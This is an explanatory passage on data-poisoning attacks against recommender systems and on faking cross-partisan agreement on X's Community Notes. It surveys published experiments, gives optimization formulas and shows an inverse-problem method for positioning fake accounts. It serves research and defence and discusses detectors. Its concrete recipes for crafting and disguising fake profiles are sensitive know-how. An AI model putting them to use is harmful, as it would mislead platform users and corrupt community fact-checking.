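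Mobasher and colleagues tested the segment attack on a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They attacked 50 films in turn. Their target audience was horror fans, defined as users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Average and bandwagon attacks had little effect on the item-based method. Even in lists of 50 recommendations, the pushed film reached no more than about 3% of users. The segment attack had a modest effect on users as a whole but a much larger one on the horror fans, in both prediction shift and hit ratio, although it required less knowledge than the average attack. A second audience, built around Harrison Ford's films, gave similar results.

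The effect was stronger when the segment was better defined. It was strongest among people who liked three of the horror films, but still strong among those who liked only two. Using the same dataset, Williams and colleagues reported a shift of about 0.6 points for horror fans with an attack size of 1%, or about ten fake profiles. The user-based method did even worse against the same attack, so the item-based method was still more resistant, though no longer safe.

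*Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) reported that both methods were highly vulnerable to particular attacks. Its simulations suggested that hybrids, which combine ratings with other information about the items, may hold up better. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* presents proofs and experiments indicating that common nearest-neighbor methods can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while a class of "linear" algorithms is relatively robust.

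All these experiments injected simulated profiles into archived ratings, so it is hard to tell from them how often such attacks have succeeded against working services. The textbook slides noted that no public information was available on any large real-world attack. They also noted that percentages can make attacks sound easier than they are, since a 3% attack on a site with a million profiles requires 30,000 fake ones. But ten profiles visibly affected a small dataset, and a small shop or niche forum may not have many more users than that dataset.

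The classic attacks are also limited because each follows a fixed recipe. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, that a defender who has worked out the recipe can recognize the profiles it produces. Later researchers therefore computed the ratings using a model of the recommender instead of choosing them by rule of thumb.

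## How are fake ratings computed against a learned model?

The average attack gives each filler film roughly its average rating, regardless of which film the attacker is promoting or which recommender the site uses. An attacker with a copy of the recommender can do better by adding fake profiles, retraining the copy, checking where the target film ranks, and then adjusting the ratings and retraining. Trying every combination is impossible, because ten fake accounts that can each click or ignore 300 items already allow 2^3000 of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find good fake ratings by trying only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

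### A problem with two levels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, wrote the attack on matrix factorization as one optimization problem inside another:

choose D′ to maximize G(F\*(D′)), where F\*(D′) = the factors F that minimize cost(D, F) + cost(D′, F)

- D is the set of real ratings and D′ the set of fake ones.
- The cost is squared error plus penalties, as in the Community Notes model, but with factors only and no intercepts.
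- F\*(D′) is the set of factors that training produces from the real and fake ratings together.
- G is the attacker's goal, a number that goes up as the attack succeeds.

The inner problem is the site's ordinary training. The attacker solves the outer problem and can affect the factors only by changing D′. The attacker can add only a limited number of fake accounts, each rating a limited number of items, and every rating must fit the site's scale.

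To promote a film, the attacker sets G to the sum of the film's predicted ratings over all honest users. To spoil the service, the attacker sets G to the total squared change in predictions for items that people have not rated. Li and colleagues also let the attacker combine the two goals with weights. An attacker who wants to promote one film without disturbing other recommendations, and so attract less attention, gives the spoiling goal a negative weight.

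The attacker raises G in small steps. At each step, they calculate how G would change if each fake rating went up slightly, adjust all the fake ratings in the directions that increase G, bring any outside the permitted scale back within it, and retrain the model.

### Passing a gradient through training

The chain rule splits the effect of fake account v's rating of item i into two parts:

dG/dr_vi = (dG/dF\*) × (dF\*/dr_vi)

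It is easy to calculate how G changes with the factors, since G is a short formula. It is harder to calculate how the factors change with a rating, since they come out of a training procedure. Li and colleagues used the fact that once training has finished, no small change in a factor reduces the cost any further. The slope of the cost is zero there, and that gives an equation for every factor. With one factor per user and item, the equation for item i rearranges to

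f_i = Σ f_u r_ui / (λ + Σ f_u²)

The sums include everyone who rated the item, honest or fake, and ratings are measured relative to the base level. Raising fake account v's rating by one point therefore changes the item's factor by f_v / (λ + Σ f_u²).

*Village Wedding*, from the table of invented films near the beginning, shows what this means. Ana, Ben and Carla have factors of +1, +0.5 and −1 and rated the film 1, 2 and 5, against a base level of 3. With λ = 0.25, the film's factor is −4.5 / 2.5 = −1.8, and Ana's predicted rating is 1.2. Now a fake account gives the film five stars:

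| Fake account's factor | Film's factor | Ana's predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| No fake account | −1.80 | 1.2 |
| +0.1 | −1.71 | 1.3 |
| +1 | −0.71 | 2.3 |

The same five stars have about twelve times as much effect on Ana's prediction when they come from an account that the model has placed beside her. (Dev, on the other side of the axis, would see his prediction fall from 3.9 to 3.4 in the last row.)

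Li and colleagues' formula is approximate because it holds the users' factors fixed while a rating changes. It therefore leaves out the indirect effect of a filler rating, which changes the fake account's own factor and so changes how much the account's five-star rating of the target counts. Li and colleagues also derived a similar gradient for nuclear norm minimization, another method of filling in a ratings table, which directly penalizes complexity in the completed table.

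### Keeping the fake profiles ordinary

Climbing the gradient alone produces odd-looking users. In Li and colleagues' basic version, each fake account rates a random selection of films, while real people mostly rate well-known ones. They therefore added a preference for ordinary ratings. For each film j they calculated the mean ξ_j and variance σ_j² of the honest ratings, and they gave every set of fake ratings a probability proportional to

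exp( −Σ (r_vj − ξ_j)² / 2σ_j² + β G )

The sum grows as the fake ratings depart from the averages, so unusual profiles are improbable. The term β G makes effective profiles more probable, so raising β makes the profiles more effective but also more conspicuous. Li and colleagues drew profiles from this distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient as before but adds a little random noise at every step.

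They tested both versions on MovieLens data, which by then held 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. The undisguised profiles, made by gradient climbing alone, reduced prediction accuracy the most, and the disguised ones did slightly less damage. Both did more damage than profiles with random ratings of random films, and both were better at raising the rating of a chosen film. A statistical test comparing the films that fake and real users had rated detected the undisguised profiles (p < 0.05) but not the disguised ones (p of about 0.7 with β = 0.6). The high p-value means only that this particular test found no difference.

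Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. They justified this as a way to measure the worst case, which is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the damage an attacker with less information could do.

### Aiming at the list people see

Since a higher predicted rating may still put a film on nobody's list, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, made the hit ratio the attacker's goal. A hit ratio is awkward for gradient methods because it stays flat until the target enters somebody's list and then jumps. Fang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth stand-in. For each user u and each item i on that user's current list, the attacker pays a penalty of

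g(r̂_ui − r̂_ut), with g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/b))

This term is close to 1 while item i outranks the target t and close to 0 once the target overtakes it. Minimizing the total pushes the target up many recommendation lists at once.

Their program computes one fake account at a time and lets ratings take any value on the scale. It keeps the 20 items with the highest computed values as fillers, then replaces each value with a rating drawn from a bell curve around the item's real average. The finished profile is an average attack with fillers chosen by the program.

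Fang and colleagues also suspected that some honest users matter more than others to the target's predictions, and they looked for them with influence functions. An influence function estimates how a trained model's prediction would change if one piece of training data had never existed, without retraining. For user k's rating of item j and the prediction r̂_ot of user o's rating of the target, the estimate is

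(1/|E|) ∇r̂_otᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_kj

Here |E| is the number of ratings. The last term, ∇ℓ_kj, is the rating's pull on the model's factors. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts that pull into a shift in the trained factors. The gradient ∇r̂_ot converts the shift into a change in the prediction. Adding up these effects over a user's ratings gives that user's influence, and the attack then considers only the 400 most influential users.

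On Yelp data, with 11,534 users and 25,229 businesses, the target appeared in the top ten for 0.15% of users before any attack. The attacks raised that share as follows:

| Attack | 0.3% fake users | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, undisguised | 2.2% | 16.2% | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Li and colleagues, disguised | 2.6% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 64.3% |
| Fang and colleagues, all users | 6.2% | 23.0% | 43.2% | 68.1% |
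| Fang and colleagues, influential users | 6.4% | 22.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% |

Aiming at lists helps most when fake accounts are scarce. Picking out influential users adds little, and at 0.5% it adds nothing. (On a dataset of Amazon music ratings it raised the figure at 0.5% from 13.6% to 15.2%.)

Fang and colleagues stress that their attack still works against a detector trained to recognize fake profiles, and at larger attack sizes it does. At an attack size of 5%, the target was still in the top ten for 45% of Yelp users after the suspected fakes were removed. But at 0.5%, the detector cut that share from 22.6% to 4.7%. The detector was trained on 800 labeled fakes made by the same attack, which most defenders can't expect to have.

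### Attacking a model that nobody outside can see

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, criticized earlier work for using inexact gradients and for testing fake profiles on the same model used to compute them.

Li and colleagues' formula follows how fake data change the items' factors but not the users' factors, so Tang and colleagues overstate when they write that earlier attacks completely ignored the way fake data change the trained parameters. To get the whole effect, Tang and colleagues recorded every step of training and then worked backward through the steps, a technique called unrolling. Each step is a simple update, so the chain rule applies to it directly, and the result includes the indirect effect through the filler ratings.

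Unrolling takes a lot of memory because the computer must store the whole model at every step. In a small artificial test with 900 honest users, 100 fake users and 300 items, unrolling all 100 training steps put the target in the top ten for 57% of users, and unrolling only the last five still put it there for 37%.

They then tested whether fake profiles computed on a surrogate would work on a different recommender. The data were check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing network, with 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. They computed 131 fake users (1%) against a matrix factorization surrogate and added them to the training data of six models. A hit meant that at least one of five target venues appeared in a user's top 50:

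| Model under attack | Popular targets, before → after | Unpopular targets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 10.1% → 14.1% | 0.05% → 1.8% |
| ItemAE (neural network that compresses each item's record) | 10.4% → 12.7% | 0.05% → 1.4% |
| NCF (neural version of matrix factorization) | 11.8% → 12.5% | 0.2% → 1.8% |
| Mult-VAE (neural network that compresses each user's record) | 9.6% → 16.8% | 0.3% → 1.1% |
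| CML (places users near the items they like) | 11.6% → 16.0% | 0.2% → 1.7% |
| Item-based filter | 15.0% → 25.5% | 0.7% → 1.9% |

The attack transfers to other models, even an item-based filter with no learned factors, but its effect varies. The gain on NCF for popular venues is under one percentage point. Profiles computed with the older, partial gradient did much worse in most cases.

The attack multiplied unpopular venues' exposure many times, but they still reached fewer than 2% of users. Lam and Riedl, by contrast, found that obscure films were the easiest to push in user-based recommenders. Tang and colleagues suggest that an unpopular item starts farther from most users in the space of learned factors, so the fakes have to move it farther.

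They also found that the fake users didn't form a visible cluster when plotted with the same kind of model as the surrogate, but looked suspicious when plotted with Mult-VAE. A defender can therefore examine the accounts with a different model from the one the attacker optimized against.

Tang and colleagues still assumed that the attacker had the training data. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) relaxed that assumption for neural recommenders. It reports that its attack stays effective on three datasets when the attacker sees only part of the ratings and does not know the network's architecture. In *Reverse Attack* (2021), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues gave the attacker neither the algorithm nor the rating history. They built a surrogate model that estimates which items the real system treats as similar, then used attacks computed on it against several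 kinds of collaborative filter.

Attackers can do without gradients by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when they work, and gradually learns which ones work best. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied this to recommenders that the attacker can't inspect. According to the review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), the program chooses which fake data to inject, one step at a time, and uses the rewards to improve its strategy. The review also describes an attack that used "spy users", accounts whose recommendations show the attacker how well the injected data worked.

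Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and the review lists poor data efficiency and unstable learning as its main drawbacks. On a live service, every trial would mean injecting data and waiting for a response. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) therefore trained its attack on a simulated recommender, using influence functions to avoid retraining the simulator each time, and then relied on the attack transferring to the real target. The attack outperformed existing ones on two datasets and four recommendation models. But the simulator is a surrogate, so this method, like other surrogate-based attacks, depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

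Many newer recommenders use contrastive learning, which makes altered copies of a user's or item's record and trains the model to place those copies close together and different records further apart. Wang and colleagues list attacks on these recommenders, and on those built on large language models, among the recent work that older surveys had not covered. Recommenders trained this way are still vulnerable to fake accounts, because their training examples come from the same records that fake accounts can add to.

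### Promoting one item through another

On a large service, fake accounts equal to even 1% of users would number in the thousands. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to use only 0.1% or 0.05%, by promoting the target through a "trigger item", a second item that is easier to promote.

Suppose a publisher wants to promote a cookbook to people who read thrillers. The cookbook's factors are far from those readers' factors, and a few fake accounts can't move them close enough. But some thriller already ranks just too low to appear in many of those readers' recommendations, so it needs only a small boost. The attacker promotes that thriller and puts both books in the same fake profiles. Because the model tends to place books close together when the same people have them, the cookbook moves toward the thriller and its readers. The older segment attack also paired a target with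 items that an audience loved. In IndirectAD, the attacker chooses the companion item for how easily it can rise in the rankings, and promotes it along with the target.

The method has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on whatever part of the data is available.
2. For each candidate trigger, the program runs one round of optimization to promote that item and measures how much the attack's loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
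3. The program creates fake profiles with otherwise random histories that contain both the trigger and the target.
4. It then refines the profiles to minimize α L_target + (1 − α) L_trigger, where each L is small when the corresponding item ranks high for the intended audience. Mao and colleagues set α at 0.5. Values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results.

The choice of trigger substantially affects the hit ratio. On Amazon book data, choosing the trigger with the optimization test gave a hit ratio of 1.14%, compared with 0.53% when choosing it by how much better it already ranked with the target audience than with other users.

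Mao and colleagues used matrix factorization as the surrogate and compared their attack with that of Tang and colleagues. These are the shares of the target audience who got the target in their top 20 when the victim was also a matrix factorization model:

| Dataset | Fake accounts | No attack | Tang and colleagues | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon books | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
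| Amazon art supplies | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
| MovieLens | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

The attack also transferred to ItemAE and Mult-VAE, where ten fake accounts on the book data reached 0.76% of the audience for each model.

These percentages represent small numbers of people. If the audience had 1,050 members, every book percentage in this comparison would correspond to a whole number of readers, with 1.14% being twelve readers and 0.38% being four. On MovieLens, the two unattacked runs differ by more than the gain from the single fake account. For Mult-VAE on the same data, the unattacked runs differ by more than either of the attack's gains.

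IndirectAD's advantage over the older attack also depends on the experiment and the number of fake accounts. With a randomly chosen audience and ten fake accounts on the book data, Tang and colleagues' attack scored zero in one of Mao and colleagues' experiments but 0.31% in another, where IndirectAD scored 0.74%. With five accounts in that second setting, the scores were 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference within the reported variation. The idea seems to help, particularly when the audience has a shared taste, but the older attack does not always fail, and IndirectAD's lead over it can be small.

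Fang and colleagues got a business onto the recommendation lists of 6% of Yelp users with fake accounts equal to 0.3% of users, although their attacker knew the model and all its data. Earlier attacks therefore did not always need the 1% that Mao and colleagues suggest.

Putting the same two items in every fake profile makes the fakes easier to detect. Mao and colleagues tested a detector that scores each profile by how often its pairs of items occur together across the site. At the 0.1% attack size, its AUC was 0.72, so it would rank a random fake above a random real user 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Linking the items in only 30% of the fake profiles lowered the AUC to 0.61 but also cut the attack's hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%. Linking them in half the profiles left the AUC at 0.72. An older graph-based detector's AUC never exceeded 0.22, which Mao and colleagues report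 as a failure to flag the fakes. But an AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector was separating the two groups and ranking them backward, so a defender who noticed could reverse the ranking.

### How realistic the tests are

Most of these papers measure an attack by its share of the user base. For a single item, it is more telling to compare the fake accounts with the honest ratings that the item already has. Dividing ratings by items in the published dataset statistics gives these averages:

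| Test | Fake accounts | Average honest ratings per item |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Amazon music, 0.5% | 44 | 6 |
| Fang and colleagues, Yelp, 0.5% | 58 | 20 |
| Tang and colleagues, Gowalla, 1% | 131 | 38 |
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books, 0.1% | 10 | 8 |
| Mao and colleagues, Steam, 0.1% | 15 | 34 |
| Mao and colleagues, MovieLens, 0.1% | 3 | 233 |

In most of these tests, the fakes outnumber the average item's honest raters, sometimes several times over. The attack with the fewest fakes relative to honest ratings also has the effect that is hardest to distinguish from chance, though the average hides large differences between items and the tests differ in other ways too. Fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users can therefore be most of the target item's raters. On a service with a hundred times as many users and a similar catalog, the same share would mean a hundred times as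 many fake accounts, but the number an attacker needs may depend more on how many honest ratings the target has. New items and new notes on Community Notes are exposed because they have few honest ratings.

Tests of transfer from a surrogate to a victim model have been fairly easy, because the two models usually learn from the same dataset or from overlapping parts of it. Mao and colleagues computed their fake ratings from half the users and attacked a model trained on all of them, which imitates a site whose data have grown since the attacker last saw them. They expect weaker results with data from an unrelated site but didn't test this. They also say that their experiments leave out account registration, bot detection and checks on the timing of activity.

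There is less evidence from working services. Mao and colleagues cite one team that made fake clicks register at YouTube, Google and Amazon, and another that attacked YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. The fake clicks relied on cross-site request forgery, a web security flaw that lets one site send requests in a visitor's name. An attack that submits valid ratings doesn't need such a flaw.

An attacker on Community Notes has less need of a surrogate, because X publishes its code and ratings.

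### Changing the item instead of the ratings

Besides fake ratings, a recommender can learn from altered item features, such as text and images, and Wang and colleagues include such changes in their definition of a poisoning attack. In their example, someone who alters key phrases or pictures in a news headline could steer misinformation to particular groups of readers.

This matters more for a recommender built on a language model, which can use an item's title and description to judge whom it would suit. If the cookbook's publisher rewrites its description in the vocabulary of thrillers, the model may place it near thriller readers before anyone has rated it. Sellers usually write their own descriptions, so the publisher needs no fake accounts or knowledge of anyone's rating history. A doctored cover could have a similar effect on a recommender that uses images.

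The model then makes the same kind of mistake as after a successful shilling attack, placing an item near people it does not suit, even though nobody has faked any agreement and every rating may be honest. The false information is about what the item is, rather than who likes it, as in a shilling attack. A search for coordinated accounts would find nothing, but comparing the description with the book might quickly show that the description is false.

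The Community Notes formula is immune to this version of the attack because it doesn't use the text of a note. Rewording a note can change its score only by changing how people rate it, so an attacker who wants to fake agreement has to supply the raters.

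## How can a few accounts imitate agreement between opposing sides?

Under Birdwatch's early 84% rule, an attacker only had to supply the raters. The rule also required at least five ratings, and it counted every rating equally, regardless of what the account had rated before. Twitter's *Introducing Birdwatch, a community-based approach to misinformation* had already listed manipulation and domination by a simple majority among the pilot's challenges.

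In *HawkEye* (2021), Mujumdar and Kumar measured how many fake accounts it would take to exploit the rule. They used all the public data from the pilot's first eleven weeks, which covered 17,682 ratings and 6,271 notes on 4,900 tweets. For each tweet, they picked a random note that wasn't already the top one and added simulated accounts one at a time until the note reached the top or they had added ten. Each account rated the chosen note "helpful" and the current top note, if there was one, "not helpful". On tweets where no note had yet qualified, the attack most often took five accounts, which matched the minimum number of ratings the rule required.

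About 45% of the notes had no ratings, so five false "helpful" ratings gave each of them a perfect record. A note with one honest "not helpful" rating needed six false ones, because five out of six is only 83.3%, which was too low. A note with two honest "not helpful" ratings needed eleven. Honest objections raised the number of false ratings needed, but most notes had few raters of any kind.

Selvam and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to the current model. Support from one side is no longer enough, so an attacker needs accounts that the model has placed in different positions.

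### Where a new account starts

A new account starts near zero on the viewpoint axis. Goyal and colleagues warn that this makes it look like a neutral evaluator, the kind whose rating affects a note most.

Their own formula for a note's score suggests a qualification. If every rater's factor and leniency stay fixed, the weight of rater u's rating in the note's intercept is proportional to

S₂ + Λ − f_u S₁

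- S₁ is the sum of the factors of everyone who rated the note.
- S₂ is the sum of the squares of those factors.
- Λ is the total penalty weight on the note's factor.

When the raters balance each other, S₁ is zero and everyone has the same weight, so a neutral newcomer has no advantage. When most raters lean one way, raters on that side have less weight and those on the other side have more.

Suppose ten honest contributors at +0.4 have all rated a note "helpful", and one more account now does the same. The middle column uses the formula as written, with the earlier values of 0.17 for μ and for each rater's leniency. In the last column, the penalty depends on the average number of ratings per note in the whole dataset (about 69) instead of the note's own number, as it does in X's production code:

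| Position of the eleventh rater | Note's intercept, formula as written | With X's scaling |
|---|---|---|
| No eleventh rater | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| +0.4 (same side) | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| −0.4 (opposite side) | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The neutral account adds more than another supporter from the same side but less than one from the opposite side. Goyal and colleagues are therefore right that the model gives newcomers more weight than is justified, though a neutral position is not always the most influential.

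X does not give a brand-new account full weight, however. The ten-rating minimum and the 66% test from the 2022 algorithm also appear in an older version of Community Notes' *Contributor Scores*, along with a requirement that each of the ten notes have at least five ratings. An account therefore needs a history before its support matters much, and the model will use that history to place the account. This hinders an attacker who only wants to cast a quick vote, but Selvam and colleagues studied how an attacker could exploit it.

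### Working backward from a position to a set of ratings

Selvam and colleagues divide their attack into two phases. In the first, the attacker has k accounts rate existing notes until the model places the accounts at different points on the viewpoint axis. In the second, all k accounts rate the target note "helpful". The second phase takes coordination but no technical skill, so most of the difficulty is in positioning the accounts.

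Normally, the program starts with an account's ratings and works out a factor. The attacker starts with the factor they want and has to find ratings that will produce it. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, and this one has a simple solution. For each existing note n, the attacker calculates the rating that the model would predict for a contributor at the desired position:

r̂_an = μ + i_a\* + i_n + f_a\* · f_n

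Here f_a\* and i_a\* are the factor and leniency the attacker wants for account a. The account then gives whichever permitted rating (0, 0.5 or 1) is closest to the prediction. If every rating matched its prediction exactly, placing the account at f_a\* would leave no error, so the program would place it there, apart from the effect of the penalties.

Take five invented notes and three accounts, with 0.17 again for μ and for each account's leniency. The table shows each predicted rating and, after the arrow, the rating the account gives:

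| Note | i_n | f_n | Account aiming for +0.4 | Account aiming for 0 | Account aiming for −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, liked by one side | 0.10 | +0.9 | 0.80 → 1 | 0.44 → 0.5 | 0.08 → 0 |
| B, liked by the other side | 0.10 | −0.9 | 0.08 → 0 | 0.44 → 0.5 | 0.80 → 1 |
| C, liked by nearly everyone | 0.45 | 0 | 0.79 → 1 | 0.79 → 1 | 0.79 → 1 |
| D, disliked by nearly everyone | −0.20 | +0.1 | 0.18 → 0 | 0.14 → 0 | 0.10 → 0 |
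| E, slightly one-sided | 0.15 | +0.4 | 0.65 → 0.5 | 0.49 → 0.5 | 0.33 → 0.5 |
| Factor that best fits the five ratings | | | +0.50 | −0.02 | −0.53 |

The accounts rate C, D and E identically and differ only on the two partisan notes. The fitted factors in the last row, which are calculated without the penalties, overshoot the targets because the form offers only three answers, so an account that should give A a 0.80 has to give it a 1. Over a longer history, these rounding errors partly cancel, and in the real model the penalty also pulls the factor toward zero.

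The attacker can use this method without knowing which note the accounts will eventually support, so the accounts can be in position before anyone writes that note.

Representing a viewpoint as a single number helps the attacker. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the geometry of Community Notes, X keeps this number, called a factor, one-dimensional "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add dimensions as its data grow. With only one dimension, two accounts are on opposite sides if their factors have different signs.

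Other ways of deciding whom to trust have a similar weakness. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to contributors whose past ratings have tracked the quality of notes. They acknowledge that an attacker could build a reputation by rating many notes honestly, then exploit it on a few targets.

### Forecasting how the model will place a note

The attacker needs i_n and f_n for every note the accounts rate, and has to predict them for notes too new to appear in X's published data. Selvam and colleagues tested whether a note's text is enough to predict them.

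They used a commercial language model to turn each note into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the note's meaning. They then trained a small neural network to predict the note's intercept and factor from that list. The input did not include the post that the note was about or the content of any pages the note linked to.

They got the correct scores by running X's production code on the full dataset. They kept only notes with at least 26 ratings, about half of all notes, because the model's estimates are less reliable for notes with fewer. They trained the network on 426,535 notes written up to September 2024 and tested it on 114,976 later notes, from November 2024 to January 2025.

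Selvam and colleagues describe the accuracy as moderate. They plot the errors instead of giving a single figure, and the errors cluster around zero for both numbers. Evidently, one can tell a good deal about who will like a note from its subject and wording.

The network did not have to judge whether a note was true. It had to predict what the scoring program would conclude about it, which is all that the attacker needs in order to choose a rating. (X's developer terms forbid outsiders to train models on the text of notes. This gives X grounds to act against an attacker, but it doesn't make the forecast any harder.)

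### A hundred simulated accounts

To test the positioning phase, Selvam and colleagues added 100 simulated accounts to X's public data as of 29 January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They spaced the accounts' target factors evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, a range that covers most real contributors, and set every account's target leniency to the average for all contributors. Each account used the method above to rate 100 randomly chosen existing notes, with the network's predictions in place of the real note parameters.

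Selvam and colleagues then reran the matrix factorization with the new ratings included. The accounts' factors ranged from about −0.4 to 0.4.

Together, the 100 accounts added 10,000 ratings, about 0.008% of the total. They only needed to get positions on the axis, not to change the axis itself, which depends on millions of other ratings.

The accounts fell somewhat short of the most extreme targets, probably in part because the penalty on factors pulls every account toward the center. Forecast errors probably explain some of the rest. If the network gets a note's factor wrong, the account's rating of that note fits its supposed viewpoint less well, and the model infers a weaker viewpoint.

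A range of −0.4 to 0.4 is still wide enough for the attack. Its two ends are the positions from which ten supporters lifted a note well past the threshold in the earlier example. Nor do the positions have to be exact. When Selvam and colleagues let each supporting account miss its ideal position by up to 0.15, the attack needed at most one additional rating in 99% of cases. (Some weak notes need fewer than ten false ratings in total.)

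The simulation made positioning harder than it would be for a real attacker in two ways. The accounts rated random notes, whereas an attacker could choose notes that divide contributors more clearly. The accounts also relied on predictions even for old notes, whose parameters anyone can reconstruct. But the simulation may also have made positioning easier, because a random sample of existing notes could include some from the network's training data, and the network's predictions would be more accurate for those than for new notes.

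The more important limitation is that the experiment tested only the core model. X's deployed system adds models for particular topics and groups of contributors, as *Two Fault Lines* describes. It also has several filters, one of which requires a note's own factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The simulation therefore shows that accounts can acquire opposing viewpoints in the core model through ratings alone, but not how often a complete attack would get past the other models and filters.

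An account that followed the published method exactly would also leave an unusual pattern of ratings. Half of the recent notes that Selvam and colleagues analyzed had an intercept below 0.24. For a note with an intercept of 0.24, an account at the center of the axis would calculate a rating of 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.24 = 0.58 and so choose "somewhat helpful". Real contributors choose that answer in only 3.1% of ratings, so an account that chose it much more often would stand out. However, an attacker need not follow the method exactly.

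Selvam and colleagues did all of this in a simulation, using X's open-source code, and did not manipulate any notes on the live platform. Four of them (Baxter, Hilgard, Miller and Coleman) work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam previously interned on the same team. These ties are a reason to want independent tests of the countermeasures X deployed before the paper came out.

### How the attack differs from shilling

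Shilling and synthetic consensus both work because an account's ratings determine where the model places it, but they require different kinds of fake accounts. A shilling profile resembles the people whose recommendations the attacker wants to change. The two fakes that changed Emma's predicted rating both looked like people with her taste, so they also resembled each other. For synthetic consensus, some of the accounts must look like people who usually disagree with the others. Their past ratings should differ on divisive notes, because those differences make their agreement on the target count for more.

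An attacker on Community Notes also has to position an account before it can help a target, whereas a shilling profile usually arrives complete, including its rating of the target. Making 100 ratings to position an account would be a lot of work for a single vote, but the account keeps its position and can support other notes.

Reusing the accounts also makes them easier to find. Ten contributors with different viewpoints may well agree about one note by chance. If the same ten keep agreeing on weak notes, chance is an unlikely explanation. X checks for such patterns. An attacker who uses each account only once leaves less of a pattern but has to position new accounts for every note.

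| | Shilling a recommender | Synthetic consensus on Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Promote or demote an item, or spoil the recommendations in general | Build up accounts that can fake agreement on many different notes |
| Score attacked | The predictions or rankings that individual users receive | The note's intercept, a single score for everyone |
| What accounts may rate | Any items in the catalog, usually all at once in experiments | Any notes the accounts choose, but mainly new ones as targets |
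| Knowledge available | Often only public averages and bestseller lists, since large services reveal little about their models | The scoring code, and all ratings after 48 hours |
| Reuse of accounts | Limited, because attackers usually design a profile for a particular target or audience | High, because an account's position is useful for any later note |
| Visible traces | Profiles that follow a common recipe or repeat the same combinations of items | Accounts with opposing histories that repeatedly support the same notes |

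## How many ratings does it take to get a weak note shown?

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends mostly on the honest ratings a note already has. Suppose twenty contributors, all at −0.5 on the viewpoint axis, have rated a note "helpful". X's formula gives the note a score of about 0.24, below the 0.40 threshold for showing it. Five more "helpful" ratings from accounts at +0.4 raise it above the threshold. If the twenty contributors had come from both sides and half of each side had objected, the attacker would need 35 accounts. The rest of this section explains how both figures follow from the core formula alone.

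### The score as the height of a line

If every rater's factor and leniency stay fixed, the model scores a note by fitting a straight line to its ratings. Each rating is a point, where x is the rater's factor and y is the rating minus μ and the rater's leniency. The line's slope is f_n, and its height at x = 0 is the note's score, i_n. If μ and the leniency are both 0.17, a Helpful rating (1) has y = 0.66 and a Not Helpful rating (0) has y = −0.34.

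The penalties λ_f on slope and λ_i on height still apply. With only two unknowns, this kind of fit, known as ridge regression, has an exact solution, which Selvam and colleagues write out:

i_n = (A·T − S₁·P) / D

f_n = (C·P − S₁·T) / D

- T is the sum of the y values, and P is the sum of x times y.
- S₁ is the sum of the raters' factors. It is zero when the two sides balance.
- A = S₂ + Nλ_f, where S₂ is the sum of the squared factors and N is the number of ratings. A large A means the ratings pin down the slope well.
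- C = N(1 + λ_i) is the number of ratings, inflated by the penalty on height.
- D = A·C − S₁².

When the raters' viewpoints balance, S₁ is zero and the score is T/C, an average pulled slightly toward zero. When the raters lean one way, S₁·P removes the part of their support that viewpoint can explain.

Four Helpful ratings, all from raters at −0.5, give S₁ = −2, S₂ = 1, T = 2.64 and P = −1.32. With λ_f = 0.03 and λ_i = 0.15, A = 1.12, C = 4.6 and D = 1.152. The score is (1.12 × 2.64 − 2 × 1.32) / 1.152 = 0.275, and the slope is −0.69. The line passes through 0.62 at x = −0.5, close to the four points, and falls to 0.275 at the center.

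No rater sits at the center, though, so the score is an extrapolation. The four points don't determine it, because they all lie at a single spot and a line of any slope can pass through that spot. The penalties determine it instead, and they produce a sloping line with a modest height at zero. Adding one point elsewhere can therefore change the score a lot.

### What one more rating does

Selvam and colleagues also derive the change in the score when one rating arrives from a rater at x:

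Δi_n = [ (A₁ − S₁x)·R + λ_f f_n (S₁ + x) − λ_i i_n (A₁ + x²) ] / [ D₁ + A₁ + C₁x² − 2S₁x ]

Here A₁ = A + λ_f, C₁ = C + λ_i and D₁ = A₁C₁ − S₁², all calculated from the ratings already there.

R is the prediction error, the new y minus the height of the old line at x. A rating exactly on the line has R = 0 because it matches the program's prediction.

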